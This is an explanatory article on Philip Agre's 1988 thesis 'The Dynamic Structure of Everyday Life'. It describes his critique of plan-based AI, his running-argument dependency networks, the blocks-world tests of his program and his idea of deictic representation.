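# Philip Agre's thesis "The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life"

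## The planning view of action and Agre's study of ordinary activity

Philip Agre's *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* is a doctoral thesis in artificial intelligence (AI) about how people carry out ordinary activities such as making breakfast, washing dishes and walking to work. Agre did the research at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and submitted the thesis on October 12, 1988. Michael Brady, a professor of information engineering at Oxford, supervised it. Agre argues that people mostly improvise within familiar routines, and that AI researchers were wrong to model action as running a program-like plan.

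The thesis has three parts. Part A contains the method, the vocabulary and most of the observations of daily life. Part B presents running arguments, a way of organising improvised action in which an agent (a person, animal or robot) keeps working out afresh what to do now. Part C presents deictic representation, in which the agent picks things out by their relation to itself and their role in what it is doing. Parts B and C each illustrate their idea with a computer program.

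The project began some years earlier, with a talk Agre gave at the laboratory in November 1984 and wrote up as a working paper, *The Structures of Everyday Life* (1985). The paper was already about routines and the "hassles" that recur in them, such as cough syrup spilling from an overfilled spoon. But Agre then believed that the structures of everyday life reflect structures in the mind. By 1988 he held nearly the opposite view, that much of the order in daily life arises from the interaction between people and their surroundings and need not correspond to anything in the mind.

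### The planning view and Agre's alternative

The view that Agre opposes took its most influential form in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. Behaviorist psychologists had explained conduct as learned responses to stimuli, with little interest in what happened between the two. Miller and his colleagues proposed that a mental structure, which they called a Plan, connects them. They defined a Plan as "any hierarchical process in the organism" that can control the order of a series of operations, and supposed it was essentially a computer program. On this account, a morning divides into dressing, eating breakfast and answering letters, and each of these divides further until one reaches basic actions. A person with a goal chooses a suitable Plan and executes it. AI researchers later wrote programs, known as planners, to construct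 new Plans.

Agre capitalises "Plan" and "Planning" to distinguish this technical notion from the plans that people make. The distinction matters because Miller and his colleagues also used the word for a rough sketch of a course of action. In a later essay on his years in the field, Agre (1997) described the term as elastic. Researchers used it narrowly when they specified a program, but broadly enough to cover any orderly behaviour when they talked about life. Denying that people live by Plans therefore seemed to mean denying that any coherent process orders what they do. This elasticity also limits Agre's own case, because no observation could refute the broad version. His evidence can bear only on the narrow one, in which a finished, program-like structure determines the action.

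Agre describes the planning view as the claim that activity is organised only because the agent has built and used a representation of it. On this view, surprises are marginal and life is a series of problems to solve. Agre replies that everyday life is almost wholly routine, even in its difficult moments. A person working on an unfamiliar problem still looks around, draws diagrams, asks for help and keeps her balance, all of which she has done countless times. He also explains why the planning view seems natural. People discuss their problems, buy books about them and set up institutions to deal with them, but they don't comment on the parts of the day that go smoothly, so a theorist who relies on intuition will think mostly about problems.

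Agre next claims that people improvise. They continually redecide what to do, and they usually recommit to the course they were on. *What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988), a memo Agre wrote with his fellow student David Chapman, gives the example of someone walking through the kitchen door to fetch a pen. The door may turn out to be shut, or there may be a pen on a desk just outside the kitchen. A sensible person takes account of either, but a program that runs a Plan step by step can do so only if the planner provided for it. Some planning researchers had responded by letting the executing program hand control back to the planner when something went wrong. Agre and Chapman compared this to waiting for a car to hit something before changing direction. The comparison is a little unfair to planners that watch for trouble, but it does identify a gap, since an unexpected opportunity does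 not register as a failure.

Finally, Agre holds that the world is fundamentally benign. Things tend to stay where people put them, and people can often look instead of working something out. Agre does not measure how routine or how benign life is. His "almost wholly" is a judgement from long observation, and it is most plausible for the familiar tasks he chose to study, which adults carry out alone.

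Agre grants that people use plans but treats this as fairly peripheral. Following the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, he sees a plan as one resource among many for deciding what to do. Agre and Chapman compare using a plan to following instructions in ordinary language. The user has to work out how the words apply to the situation, and the person who made the plan counts on the user's good sense.

### Chapman's result and why Agre set it aside

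Agre could have tried to refute Planning mathematically. Chapman (1985), in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, reduced the leading planners of the day to one simple algorithm, TWEAK, and proved it correct. TWEAK leaves the order of a Plan's steps partly open while it works, so it must keep checking whether a given condition will hold at a given point, whatever order the steps finally take. The check is fast only because TWEAK's language for describing actions is very limited.

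Chapman illustrates the difficulty with the example of a block that has room for two others on top. Suppose a Plan contains three steps, in no fixed order, that each put a block there. Any one step leaves room for another, so a check that considers the steps singly finds no conflict, but any two fill the space and make the third impossible. The obvious remedies are to examine every order or every subset of the steps, but the number of either grows exponentially. Chapman proved that the check becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast on all large cases, once the language can express any of several realistic features. One of these is indirect effects, as when moving a block to another room also moves the block on top of it.

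Agre combined Chapman's published and unpublished results into a list of eight assumptions. Checking a Plan is tractable only if all of them hold:

- every action is a single, indivisible unit;
- every statement about the world is a simple one, without logical structure;
- the Plan has no loops or branches;
- actions have no indirect effects;
- an action's effects do not depend on the situation;
- there are no limits on resources;
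- a goal is a set of simple facts to bring about;
- nothing in the world changes of its own accord.

Ordinary life constantly violates every one of these. Chapman's results also mattered to planning researchers. Bylander (1994) called his analysis perhaps the most important set of complexity results for planning, since virtually all other planners were as expressive as TWEAK.

Agre and Chapman were at first delighted by the theorems and hoped to use them in a general argument against Planning, but Agre declines to do so in the thesis. The theorems concern the worst case as problems grow without limit, and nobody expects a person to solve the worst case by planning. The average case would be more relevant, but Agre sees no defensible way to define an average planning situation. A defender of Planning could also accept methods that occasionally fail, or Plans that are only approximately right.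 Chapman himself had listed similar ways around the theorems.

Agre's restraint seems correct. An engineer can learn from the theorems that a general-purpose planner with realistic actions will not be both fast and reliable in every case, but it does not follow that people do without Plans. By his account, he and Chapman soon saw that the theorems were of little value for their purpose, but they kept citing them. In a memo of September 1988, a month before Agre submitted the thesis, they listed computational intractability first among their reasons for doubting that plans are programs.

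Agre's deeper objection to arguing from complexity theory is that the theory concerns a machine that must receive a complete description of a problem before it starts, then works in isolation and returns an answer. He regards this as an instance of mentalism, his word for psychology that is built on metaphors of inside and outside and typically posits a copy of the world in the head. He prefers interactionism, which starts from how agents interact with their surroundings. On this view, a search is first of all somebody rummaging for tin-snips on a messy workbench. He presents the two as habits of speech that guide research, and he concedes that no formal argument could disprove mentalism.

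### Machinery, dynamics and routines

The thesis's central distinction, between machinery and dynamics, follows from this preference. Machinery is the physical device inside an agent, whether a brain or a circuit. A dynamic is a regularity in how a certain kind of agent interacts with a certain kind of world. Agre's simplest example is a stack of bowls in a kitchen cupboard. People take a bowl from the stack, wash it and return it to the top, so the bowls that nobody uses sink to the bottom. Nobody intends this or needs a representation of it. The sinking depends as much on gravity and the shape of bowls as on the person. The dynamic is a theorist's description of what many separate acts add up to, and does not itself cause anything.

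A routine is a dynamic that belongs to one individual, a frequently repeated pattern of interaction between that person and the world. For example, a driver may weave down a street along the same line every day simply because the potholes are always in the same places. She makes the same sensible choice each time without following a stored procedure, and an observer sees these repeated choices as a pattern.

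From this Agre derives a rule he calls machinery parsimony, which is to postulate the simplest machinery that fits the dynamics one understands. When a theory seems to need an extra mechanism, the researcher should first observe what people do. Agre extends the rule to robots because he thinks human activity is the way it is for good reasons, and that those reasons should apply to robots too. This is a large assumption, since a robot has a different body and may have easy access to memory or calculation that people lack. The rule also depends on which dynamics the researcher has noticed. Agre leaves out learning, social interaction and childhood, and machinery adequate for the rest may prove too simple when researchers include them.

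### How Agre observed everyday life

Agre began by looking for real examples of planning. He filled notebooks with detailed accounts of things that had just happened to him, and with Chapman he developed a procedure that Agre later named "intermediation". He would write down an episode, such as silverware slipping into the garbage disposal while he washed the dishes, and name whatever in it seemed relevant to a technical question. He chose names of middling abstraction, such as "hassle". Afterwards he noticed hassles in other activities without trying to. He did this regularly for a couple of years.

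Agre also studied other people, though less systematically. In the working paper he describes steering conversations toward breakfast cereal and learning that many people have private tricks for slicing a banana. Most of those who cut it with the spoon believed that nobody else did. By the time of the thesis he was also watching videotapes a frame at a time. He came closest to a controlled observation with his record player. He suspected that if he always played the same side of a record, that side would always be facing up when he took the record from its sleeve. One evening he went through the routine about thirty times, wrote down every detail, and concluded that he was right.

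In 1985 Agre called his method introspection and defended the word. In the thesis he rejects the word because he was recounting what happened during an activity, not sitting still to inspect his own mind. This distinction holds for most of the stories, which concern coats, doors and streets. It is weaker where he reports what he was looking for or what did not occur to him.

Agre's reading gave him terms for what he saw. Harold Garfinkel, the sociologist who founded ethnomethodology, studied how people sustain social order from moment to moment through their cooperative actions. The anthropologist Jean Lave found that people who did badly on school arithmetic tests made complex calculations successfully in the supermarket, and she concluded that thinking does not happen only in the head. Suchman applied Garfinkel's approach to office machines. Agre took from the philosopher Martin Heidegger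 the idea that people experience things through the part those things play in their current projects. He warns that most of the writers he draws on would be wary of how he uses their work. He found Garfinkel and Heidegger impenetrable at first because he was trying to read them as specifications for a mechanism.

One story in the thesis covers four winter days. Agre, tired of having his coat clutter his office, left it on a file cabinet just outside, walked in and tossed the door shut behind him. The door did not slam, and he found an edge of the coat caught in the jamb and moved it. On the second day he did the same thing and the door again did not slam, but he knew why at once. On the third day he realised the danger as he turned to go in. On the fourth he put the coat down well away from the door. Agre calls this pattern, in which something a person learns late in a routine moves toward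 its beginning, backward transfer. He explains it by a mechanism that stores conclusions together with their reasons.

The second day is the strongest evidence, because Agre repeated the mistake, which he should not have done if he had revised a stored Plan after the first mishap. This counts against deliberate revision, though a planner that learned gradually could produce the same sequence. Agre also says that noticing backward transfer speeds it up, for reasons he does not understand. If so, an observer who has trained himself to notice such things is likely to see more of the effect than other people would.

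### The walk to the subway

Agre's longest example is his walk from his apartment on Edinboro Street, in Boston's Chinatown, to the Washington Street subway station. He had walked this route of about three blocks on about 400 mornings over three years. Agre begins with the directions he would give a stranger: left out of the door, straight across Essex Street, left up the hill, first right, and the station is on the left. These leave out most of the trip, including a detour around a fence, the crossing of a second street and an entire parking lot. No sign marks Essex Street at that corner, and "the hill" works as a description only because a person standing there can see just one. The missing sign bothered some experimental subjects who tried the directions, but they reached the station without incident.

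This example is the chapter's best evidence for treating plans as resources. The directions work because the walker supplies what they leave out, and a program that carried out only the written steps would not get past the fence. Agre argues that a fuller Plan would not solve the problem, because no list of details would ever be complete.

Other parts of the walk show how experience accumulates. At some point Agre came to see one tree as the tree that hangs too low over the sidewalk, and he began to walk around it. He didn't notice he was doing so until he became interested in routines. On Edinboro Street he had encountered puddles, ice and handtrucks, and one morning he had been hit in the face by a large live fish. He now set off each day as if nothing were wrong and changed course only when he saw something he had learned to watch for. Planners face the difficulty that nobody can prove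 an action will have no bad consequences, and Agre offers this strategy as a practical way around it. He admits that it sounds dangerous but says it works because cultures compensate for its lapses, for instance by teaching people to look around before they try something new.

The parking lot example shows that a routine, in Agre's sense, can be constant in its manner while its movements vary. The cars stood in a new arrangement every morning, and he never took a fixed path. He would head for the far corner, look for a channel between the cars, and pick a new target when the way became awkward. He still considers the crossing a routine because he adjusted where he was looking and how he was walking to each other in the same way each time. A routine also need not be efficient. Agre often found the nearest turnstiles closed and walked the length of a smelly underground passage to the others.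 Despite years of watching himself, he did not think of taking the street to the main entrance until a friend recoiled from the passage and immediately saw the alternative.

### What kind of evidence the stories are

Agre says that his narratives are not scientific data. Any event can be told as countless stories, each with its own emphasis and metaphors. His account of the subway walk is even weaker as a record, because it summarises what tended to happen rather than reporting a particular morning. Writing a routine down also made him aware of things he had never thought about, which he then had to separate from the original experience. He therefore does not claim that the stories prove his interpretations. He uses them to suggest ideas to people who design machines, whose designs are then judged by whether they work.

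Agre's own papers support this caution. In 1985 he described how a trick for setting the knob of a propane torch in the dark helped him, the next morning, to shift an automatic transmission without looking. He attributed the transfer to a large mental hierarchy of abstract models. In the thesis he explains transfers of this kind without any such hierarchy. His theory of machinery had changed, though the everyday events had not. One objection to his method is that an observer guided by concepts finds only what he is looking for. Agre replied that writing out a full episode always raised questions he had not been asking. This shows that his material could surprise him, but not that another observer would have recorded the same things.

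The method resembles ethnography, the first-hand description of how a group of people live. Agre studied activity where it normally happens, kept detailed notes, and distrusted people's accounts of their lives when nobody had looked closely. But an ethnographer usually spends long periods among other people and learns how they understand what they are doing. Agre was his own main subject, and he chose to analyse only what people do alone, which removes most of the social life that Garfinkel and Lave studied. He also did not publish recordings that others could re-examine, as sociologists who analyse taped conversations can. Unlike an ethnographer, he wanted to know how little machinery an agent needs to take part in such routines, and he tried to find out by building programs.

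## How a running argument decides what to do

Dividing an agent into a planner and an executor leaves the executor without access to the reasoning behind each step of the Plan. Agre argues that this does most harm when something goes wrong. If milk spills or tires skid, the planner regains control and must first reconstruct what the agent was trying to do and how the damage affects that goal. An agent that had followed its own reasoning all along would find this much easier.

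A designer could give the executor a list of conditions for stopping, but Agre doubts that such a list would ever end. At Oxford, he once went upstairs to talk to a colleague, saw that she was on the phone, and went to the bathroom across the hall instead of waiting. An executor could have a rule that cancels the Plan when the colleague is on the phone. But that rule would need an exception for emergencies, and that exception would need another for when the call is about a bigger emergency. The executor would have to be about as intelligent as the planner.

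Reasoning everything through afresh at each moment is too slow. Agre estimated that his program would need about five minutes to run all its rules from scratch, but it should issue new motor commands about ten times a second.

Agre's solution starts with planners that alternate short stretches of planning and execution. The world and the agent's goals usually don't change much within a few seconds. A cook who has mislaid a spoon may need a new Plan, but the ingredients are still there and an hour of cooking remains. The reasoning behind the new Plan will be almost identical to the reasoning behind the old one, so an agent that has recorded its reasons only has to redo the part that involves the spoon. Agre then shrinks the interval between planning steps toward zero, until planning and execution are no longer separate. The result is a running argument, which he defines as "a continually incrementally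 updated hierarchical argument about what to do now".

"Argument" here means the whole set of proposals, objections and reasons that currently apply. It is "hierarchical" because goals depend on other goals. A person making breakfast raises her arm to reach the refrigerator door, which she wants to open to get the milk. If she notices the milk on a shelf, she no longer has a reason to open the refrigerator, reach for the door or raise her arm. Agre borrows this scheme of goals and subgoals from the planners because he has no better account, but he says the agent does not need to store the whole tree. It can choose a first subgoal, then the first part of that, until it has decided what to do now. Other things being equal, it will perform the same actions as an agent that worked out the entire tree beforehand. An observer who sees nested activity therefore cannot infer that a Plan produced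 it.

### The dependency network

Agre's agent stores its past conclusions, linked to the reasons for them, in a dependency network so that it can update those reasons quickly. Agre assumes that new thoughts are hard to produce and that a thought that was useful once is likely to be useful again.

The network consists of propositions, such as "it is daytime" or "pick up the cup". Each proposition is always either IN or OUT. IN means roughly that the agent believes it. OUT means only that the agent has no reason to believe it, not that the agent thinks it false. When the agent reaches a new conclusion, the network stores a justification, which links the conclusion to positive and negative reasons. From then on, the conclusion is IN whenever all its positive reasons are IN and all its negative reasons are OUT. A conclusion may have several justifications, and any one of them is enough to make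 it IN. The senses make some propositions IN or OUT, and other propositions send commands to the muscles.

Each justification works like a logic gate. If it has only positive reasons, it is an AND gate: "Socrates is a person" and "all people are mortal" together switch on "Socrates is mortal". If it also has negative reasons, it is an AND-NOT gate. For example, the agent assumes that Socrates is mortal if he says he is and there is no reason to think he is lying. The network does not check whether an inference is sound, so it would also store "Plato is immortal" based on the same facts about Socrates.

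Agre excludes circular networks, in which a proposition helps to support itself. Suppose one justification makes "at work" IN when "at home" is OUT, and another does the reverse. The network then has two stable states and no way to choose between them. Other circular networks have no stable state. Even sensible-looking circles can cause trouble. If a baseball team has played seven games, won three and lost four, any two of these facts imply the third. Once all three are IN, the circle will keep "lost four" IN even if the original evidence for the losses disappears.

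Finding a stable state for a circular network is NP-complete, so it, like Chapman's check on realistic Plans, has no reliably fast method. In a non-circular network, a change passes from gate to gate, and on parallel hardware the time this takes depends only on the length of the longest chain of gates. Agre reports that non-circular networks have always been enough for his purposes and assumes they will continue to be.

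Most of this machinery was already familiar in AI. By Agre's account, Patrick Hayes invented it in 1975, and Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman invented it independently a little later. Stallman and Sussman wanted to control search. When a program's guesses led to a contradiction, it could use the recorded reasons to find the relevant guesses and leave the others alone. *The Use of Dependency Relationships in the Control of Reasoning* (Doyle, 1976), a thesis proposal at MIT, let a belief depend on the absence of another. A program could then presume something until it found evidence to the contrary. A new belief could therefore remove old ones, so Doyle proposed a process that would revise only the beliefs a change might affect. He called it "truth maintenance", a name that Agre says Doyle and most others came to regret. Unlike Agre, Doyle allowed circular dependencies. He knew that they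 could take a lot of computation to resolve, but he had been unable to construct a natural example with no solution.

What Agre adds is an account of how such a network would change a person's routines.

### Thomas and the dark parking lot

Agre explains the network using a cartoon character, Thomas, who works indoors in Boston in winter. The table shows the justifications in Thomas's head that concern the time of day. Thomas begins with the first three and acquires the others later.

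| Conclusion | Positive reasons | Negative reasons |
|---|---|---|
| It is daytime | at work | it is nighttime |
| It is daytime | outdoors, bright | none |
| It is nighttime | outdoors, dark | none |
| It is nighttime | looking out of the window, dark | none |
| It is nighttime | winter, late afternoon | none |

While Thomas is at his desk, "outdoors" is OUT, so neither of the outdoor justifications applies. "Nighttime" is OUT and "at work" is IN, so the first justification makes "daytime" IN. When he leaves at five o'clock, "at work" goes OUT, so "daytime" goes OUT too. When he steps into the dark, "nighttime" comes IN.

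This reasoning fails when it gets dark, at about half past four, because Thomas still assumes that it is day. One afternoon, wanting a beer, he looks out toward the parking lot and is startled to find it dark, so he adds the fourth justification. "Nighttime" now comes IN while he is still at work, and since it is a negative reason in the first justification, "daytime" goes OUT. The new gate is permanent, so the next time he looks out on a dark parking lot, he will conclude without effort that it is night.

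Some mistakes require a change to an existing gate. For example, a solar eclipse makes it dark outdoors during the day, and nobody would have thought to mention eclipses in the original justification. Agre therefore lets the agent add a negative reason to an old justification, so that the justification no longer applies during an eclipse. He calls this intervention. This is the only change the agent can make to a gate, and it never deletes one.

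### Fewer reasons than causes

Thomas's surprise also leads him to ask why it was dark, perhaps consulting somebody or an almanac, and he adds the fifth justification. This illustrates Agre's slogan "There are fewer reasons than causes." Many things caused this thought, including Thomas's thirst and his glance through the window, but the network records only the reasons for the conclusion, that it is winter and late afternoon.

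As a result, the thought can return in situations that would never have produced it. The following Saturday, Thomas is putting on his running clothes before supper. Nothing indoors suggests that it is dark, and he isn't thinking about beer. But if he has some sense of the hour, both reasons are IN, so "Nighttime" follows and he puts on his nighttime running gear before he goes out. Agre calls this reuse "transfer". The same gate switches on because the same reasons hold, not because the network has compared the two situations or formed a general rule.

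The same slogan explains backward transfer, the pattern in Agre's story of the coat caught in the door. Suppose a routine takes a minute, and on Monday something goes wrong after thirty seconds and prompts a new conclusion. The causes of that conclusion came together only at thirty seconds, but the reasons for it may already have been present at fifteen. If they were, the conclusion will arrive at fifteen seconds on Tuesday, perhaps in time for the person to act differently.

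Agre saw the same drift in repetitive work. While alphabetizing records, he began reading the name on the next record as soon as he had filed the last. While fixing errors in a program, he repeatedly ran the compiler, which reported the line number of an error. He then went to the top of the file and counted down to that line. After a while he was going to the top before the compiler reported anything. When the program finally compiled without errors, he got confused and had to stop himself.

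The compiler story fits the theory less well than the records do. An error is the reason for going to the top of the file, so if Agre's network had recorded that reason, he could not have gone there before the error message appeared. Either the network had stored too few reasons, or he had come to expect an error, which is a different process. The slogan predicts useful transfer only when the agent records the right reasons, and the network cannot check whether they are right.

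Agre answers several objections to the theory, including that the agent can reuse an insight only in the situation where it first recorded it. He replies that two situations count as the same if they share the features that mattered to the conclusion, which is the loosest definition possible. He concedes that this depends on how the agent describes things. If every thought included the exact time and date, no justification would apply twice. The blocks-world tests later showed how much reuse depended on these descriptions.

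Another objection is that a permanent network implies that people never forget. Agre accepts this. He thinks the circuitry remains, except in cases of brain damage, but a person may never again encounter the situation that would activate it. This fits skills such as riding a bicycle, which people keep for decades. But observing behaviour could hardly refute the claim, since a memory that is never activated looks the same as one that has been lost.

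### The Life language

Agre wrote the first version of his program in 1983 for an animation system that he, Ann Marion and Jim Davis worked on at Atari Research but never completed. They wanted users to describe the characters and laws of a cartoon world, turn the system on and watch what happened. Their first goal was to animate Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf, which turned out to be hard because a simulated village settles into a routine. Shepherds tended their flocks, wolves came and went, and townspeople sat in pubs swearing at wolves. The hardest rules to write were those that made one day different from the others.

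The system's language, called Life, has two kinds of rule. An IF rule might have the shepherd ring the warning bells so long as the wolf is in sight, and an UNLESS rule might have the wolf sneak toward the sheep so long as nobody rings the bells. A conclusion in Life lasts only while the conditions supporting it hold. If forty people see the wolf, all forty ring bells, and if ten of them lose sight of it, those ten stop. In many other rule languages of the time, a rule acted when its condition came true, and its conclusion remained until another rule removed it.

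The first time a rule applies, the program has to match it against the facts, construct the conclusion and build a gate. If the wolf appears on Monday, this takes a moment. When it appears again on Tuesday, a signal passes through the gate and the bells ring at once. Agre regards a Life program as a convenient way to specify a network, and does not believe that people have rules like these in their heads.

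Agre later used Life to control a single simulated agent. On each tick of a clock, the program goes through the same loop:

1. The simulated senses set the input propositions to IN or OUT.
2. The changes spread through the network, and any rule that applies for the first time adds a new gate.
3. When nothing more changes, the simulated muscles carry out whatever actions are IN.
4. The world changes, partly because of those actions, and the loop begins again.

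At any moment, the propositions that are IN make up the agent's current argument for what it is doing. Most of them stay the same from one tick to the next.

### Proposals and objections

The rules that control the agent propose actions rather than command them. Under a three-line rule that Agre calls "the soul of argumentation", the agent takes any proposed action unless it accepts an objection to that action. An objection is itself a proposal, so the agent accepts it unless it accepts an objection to the objection, and so on to any depth.

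For example, if the agent is a hand in a simple blocks world, a rule might propose moving the hand left. The argument rule creates an AND-NOT gate with the proposal as its positive reason. There are no negative reasons yet, so the hand moves. On another occasion a tower stands in the way, and a second rule proposes the objection that the hand would bump it. Nothing counts against this objection, so it comes IN. The program adds it to the gate as a negative reason, and the hand stays where it is. If someone removes the tower, the objection goes OUT, and a proposal to move left will succeed again.

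Another part of the network might now propose moving right. One objection could be that this would take too long, and a second that saving time matters less than keeping the tower upright. The second objection stands and defeats the first, so the hand moves right. The decision lasts only one tick, so the agent has to reach it again on the next, which takes little computation once the gates exist.

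Agre adapted this scheme from one that Doyle published in 1980 as a model of how people reflect on difficult decisions. He changed the burden of proof so that an objection to an action needs justification, but the action itself doesn't. This lets different parts of the network make proposals independently. However, if moving left were an objection to moving right, and moving right an objection to moving left, the network would contain the same kind of circle as "at home" and "at work", and Agre leaves the programmer to prevent such deadlocks. He also tried to write general rules for weighing one argument against another, and found that the program could argue a single question through in as many as sixteen redundant ways. The argument rule determines how objections cancel each other, but a person has to decide beforehand which consideration should prevail, such as the tower over the time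 in the tower example.

### Acting without guarantees

The argument rule is also Agre's practical answer to the frame problem. This was originally the problem of stating in logic everything that an action leaves unchanged. Researchers also use the name for the wider difficulty from the walk to the subway, that an agent can't prove that nothing will go wrong. A planner that requires a guaranteed Plan has to deal with this difficulty before it does anything. Agre used the phrase "skid-row attitude" for a proposal he once heard to treat planning as a game against the world.

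Agre's agent avoids much of the prediction by looking. It does not have to predict whether the coffee cup is still on the desk, because it can see what is there on each tick. Agre lists twenty things that people seldom bother to anticipate, including which slots of a half-full egg carton contain eggs and how the spatula will be tangled in the drawer. For dangers that looking does not reveal, the agent acts by default and relies on the objections it has accumulated. A rule can cover the ordinary case, and the agent can add exceptions later as it encounters them.

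An agent that learns each objection from experience may make a fatal mistake before it has learned the objection that would prevent it. Agre says that if an agent proposes jumping off a cliff and no part of the network objects, it will jump.

Agre replies that most trouble is minor, and that people notice and correct it without interrupting what they are doing. He once saw something white and wispy above the oven, turned in case it was smoke, and found a small feather. Another time, he tried to light a dark hallway but switched off the light in his own room, and immediately switched it back on. He thinks people overestimate how often trouble occurs because they remember it. Somebody may make breakfast a thousand times and recall only the morning when it landed in her lap. For serious dangers that are hard to foresee, he again relies on cultures to warn people, and he adds that people get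 killed when cultures don't.

This is a reasonable description of adult life in a kitchen, though it rests on stories rather than a count of accidents. Agre admits that a light switch is an extreme case of a reversible action. He also accepts that detailed planning makes sense in a world that is both predictable and unforgiving, but says only board games are both. That is too strong, since surgeons and demolition crews work with materials that behave fairly predictably and have good reason to think through the consequences before they act.

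A warning passed on through culture protects an agent only if it becomes an objection in the network, whose reasons come IN at the right moment. A child who hears that the stove is dangerous has to connect those words with the sight of a particular stove. Agre's program did not learn this way. Instead, he let friends watch it, and when they complained about something it did, he tried to turn the complaint into a new rule. Over several months this produced several dozen arguments. The program could accumulate warnings, but people had to recognise each mistake and put the warning into a form it could use.

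### What the theory leaves unexplained

Each subgoal in a running argument serves another goal, so the chain needs a starting point. Agre calls it the First Goal, has no account of it, and suggests replacing it with a better theory of motivation. As one alternative, he notes that much of daily life consists of cycles, such as buying milk, using it up and buying more, so there is always something to do without a single ultimate aim. His program does not use this idea. The network also has no memory of recent events beyond what the agent can currently perceive. Agre acknowledges that people remember things but says he has little to contribute about memory yet.

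The largest gap is the origin of new thoughts. Agre assigns them to a "source", which supplies each new conclusion and its reasons, and he says that for the moment it works by magic. For example, Thomas notices a rectangle of bare pavement on a snowy street and works out that a car was parked there. The network explains how he can recognise the next such rectangle at once, but not how he found the answer or why the bare patch struck him as needing an explanation, which Agre says is harder to account for.

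In his defence, Agre says he is studying the steady state of routine life, in which the agent has already recorded enough thoughts to respond sensibly to whatever arises. In a text on the website Meaningness, he and Chapman describe the theory as an account of adult action when everything is going well. Agre expects the source of new thoughts to be simple, because it only has to add a little circuitry occasionally and much of the work of learning may come from other people and from the situation. He suggests that an agent might manage five new thoughts a second, but certainly not five hundred. This limits how much the source has to do but doesn't explain how it works. In the program, the source is the set of Life rules, which Agre wrote himself.

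## The blocks-world tests, deictic representation and Pengi

Agre built his running-argument program in 1984 and 1985 and wrote about forty pages of Life rules for it. He tested it in a blocks world, a simulated table with a hand and a few lettered blocks, because planning researchers had long used such worlds and they are easy to simulate. The dependency network was supposed to save the program from running most of its rules, so Agre counted how many it still had to run on each tick of its clock.

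### Moving blocks

In the first test, the program had to put block B on block C. The hand started above B and slightly to one side. On the first tick the program ran 229 rules, which broke the task into subgoals and started the hand moving left and down. It ran 8 rules on the second tick and none on the next three, because the hand was only getting lower and the program's reasons for acting had not changed. When the hand touched B, the argument for moving down lost its support, and 89 rules ran before the hand grasped the block.

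On the way to C, B bumped into C's side. An objection to pushing C stopped the hand from moving left, but the hand kept rising until B cleared C, then moved left again.

Agre put the blocks back and repeated the task. This time the program ran a single rule, to recover from the blocks' sudden jump, and the stored gates handled everything else. It made exactly the same moves, including the collision. As Agre points out, this success was guaranteed, since the network already covered every situation that came up. To test the harder question of whether the gates would transfer to other tasks, he went back twice to the network that the first task had produced. In one test he asked for B on D instead. In the other he renamed the blocks E, F, G and H, changed nothing else, and asked for F on G.

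| Rules run when | B on C, first time | B on C, repeated | B on D | F on G, blocks renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the task begins | 229 | 1 | 34 | 159 |
| the hand touches the block | 89 | 0 | 1 | 45 |
| the hand starts to carry it | 116 | 0 | 85 | 64 |
| the block hits its neighbour | 124 | 0 | no collision | 96 |

When B had to go to D, most of the reasoning about reaching for and grasping B transferred, but less of the reasoning about carrying it did. However, moving right toward D is a different activity from moving left toward C, and Agre was unsure how much transfer to expect.

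The program clearly failed the test with renamed blocks. Every move and every reason had the same form as before, yet it ran between half and three quarters as many rules as the first time. A rule can contain a variable, as in "if the hand is on x, grasp x", but the gate it produces refers only to the block that x stood for, so a gate built for B can't be used for F. Rules that mention two blocks are worse, because the number of gates they may need grows with the square of the number of blocks. Agre remarks that the program would be at its worst on an assembly line, where it would build circuits for each new item and never use them again.

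In a longer test, the program had to put D on C and then A on B. It stacked D on C, but the stack now stood between the hand and A, so the hand moved left to get around it. On the next tick, nothing lay directly beneath the hand. One rule proposed moving down toward A, another proposed moving right to centre the hand over it, and no rule objected to the combination, so the hand did both and knocked D off C.

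The argument for working on A had depended on D being on C. When D fell, that argument went OUT and the reasoning behind the first subtask came back IN. The hand chased D, caught it and put it back, mostly using gates the program already had, and then went around the stack on the other side. The program had no separate recovery procedure and did not stop to construct a new Plan, but it had caused the accident itself. Agre admits that most blocks-world planners would not make this mistake, though he adds that it could not happen in most of their simulated worlds. When he ran the task again, the program repeated all the same motions faster.

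### Three faults and their common cause

Agre found three serious faults in the program. Conclusions about one object did not transfer to another object in the same role. Performance did not improve with repetition. The program also had great trouble making arbitrary choices. If it had two subtasks whose order did not matter, the rules applied equally to both and gave it no way to pick one. Agre wrote arbitrary tie-breaking rules, but no single criterion settled every case, and resolving conflicts among the criteria took hundreds of rules. He gave up and redefined "and" in a task to mean "in this order".

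The most important shortcoming for the thesis is that the program's routines sped up but never changed. Agre had introduced the dependency network partly to explain why routines change, as when he learned over four days to keep his coat out of the door. The program did not reproduce the backward transfer he had observed in himself.

Agre had not set out to model learning, but he also offers a more specific explanation. On every tick, the simulated senses gave the program a complete list of facts about its world, such as that B was on A and the hand was touching C. A person discovers things partway through a task and can use them earlier the next time, but this program had almost nothing left to discover. Every applicable rule also ran on every tick, so a conclusion appeared as soon as its reasons were present and could not arrive any earlier the next time.

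Agre traces all three faults largely to this kind of perception, and especially to the names it supplied. Real vision does not label an object as B. Planning researchers usually left such details to others, but Agre argues that supplying the names, which was supposed to simplify planning, makes it harder. Once every object has a name, a program needs elaborate machinery to determine that what it learned about one applies to another.

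Agre thinks blocks world made the mistake hard to see. Toy blocks often have letters on them, and researchers drew each block's name inside its square, as if a program could read it there. Blocks also look alike. A spatula's shape suggests what to do with it, but a plain block's appearance doesn't show whether to move it or put another block on it, so a name is the only way to tell the blocks apart.

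The problem could also be repaired without changing the representation. Soar, a cognitive architecture by Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, kept its variables and summarised a successful series of rule firings as one large new rule. Agre objects that matching these rules against the facts can take a lot of computation. This objection is a reason to look for something simpler, but it does not show that programs with named objects cannot generalise.

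### Deictic representation

Agre instead represents things by their relation to the agent and their role in what it is doing. He calls things picked out in this way entities, such as the-cup-I-am-drinking-from. An aspect is a condition of an entity, such as the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-empty. The hyphens show that each aspect has no internal parts, so one wire in a circuit can carry it. The English phrase is only the theorist's label. The wire is connected to the cup by the agent's dealings with it, such as keeping it on a particular coaster and looking toward it when reaching.

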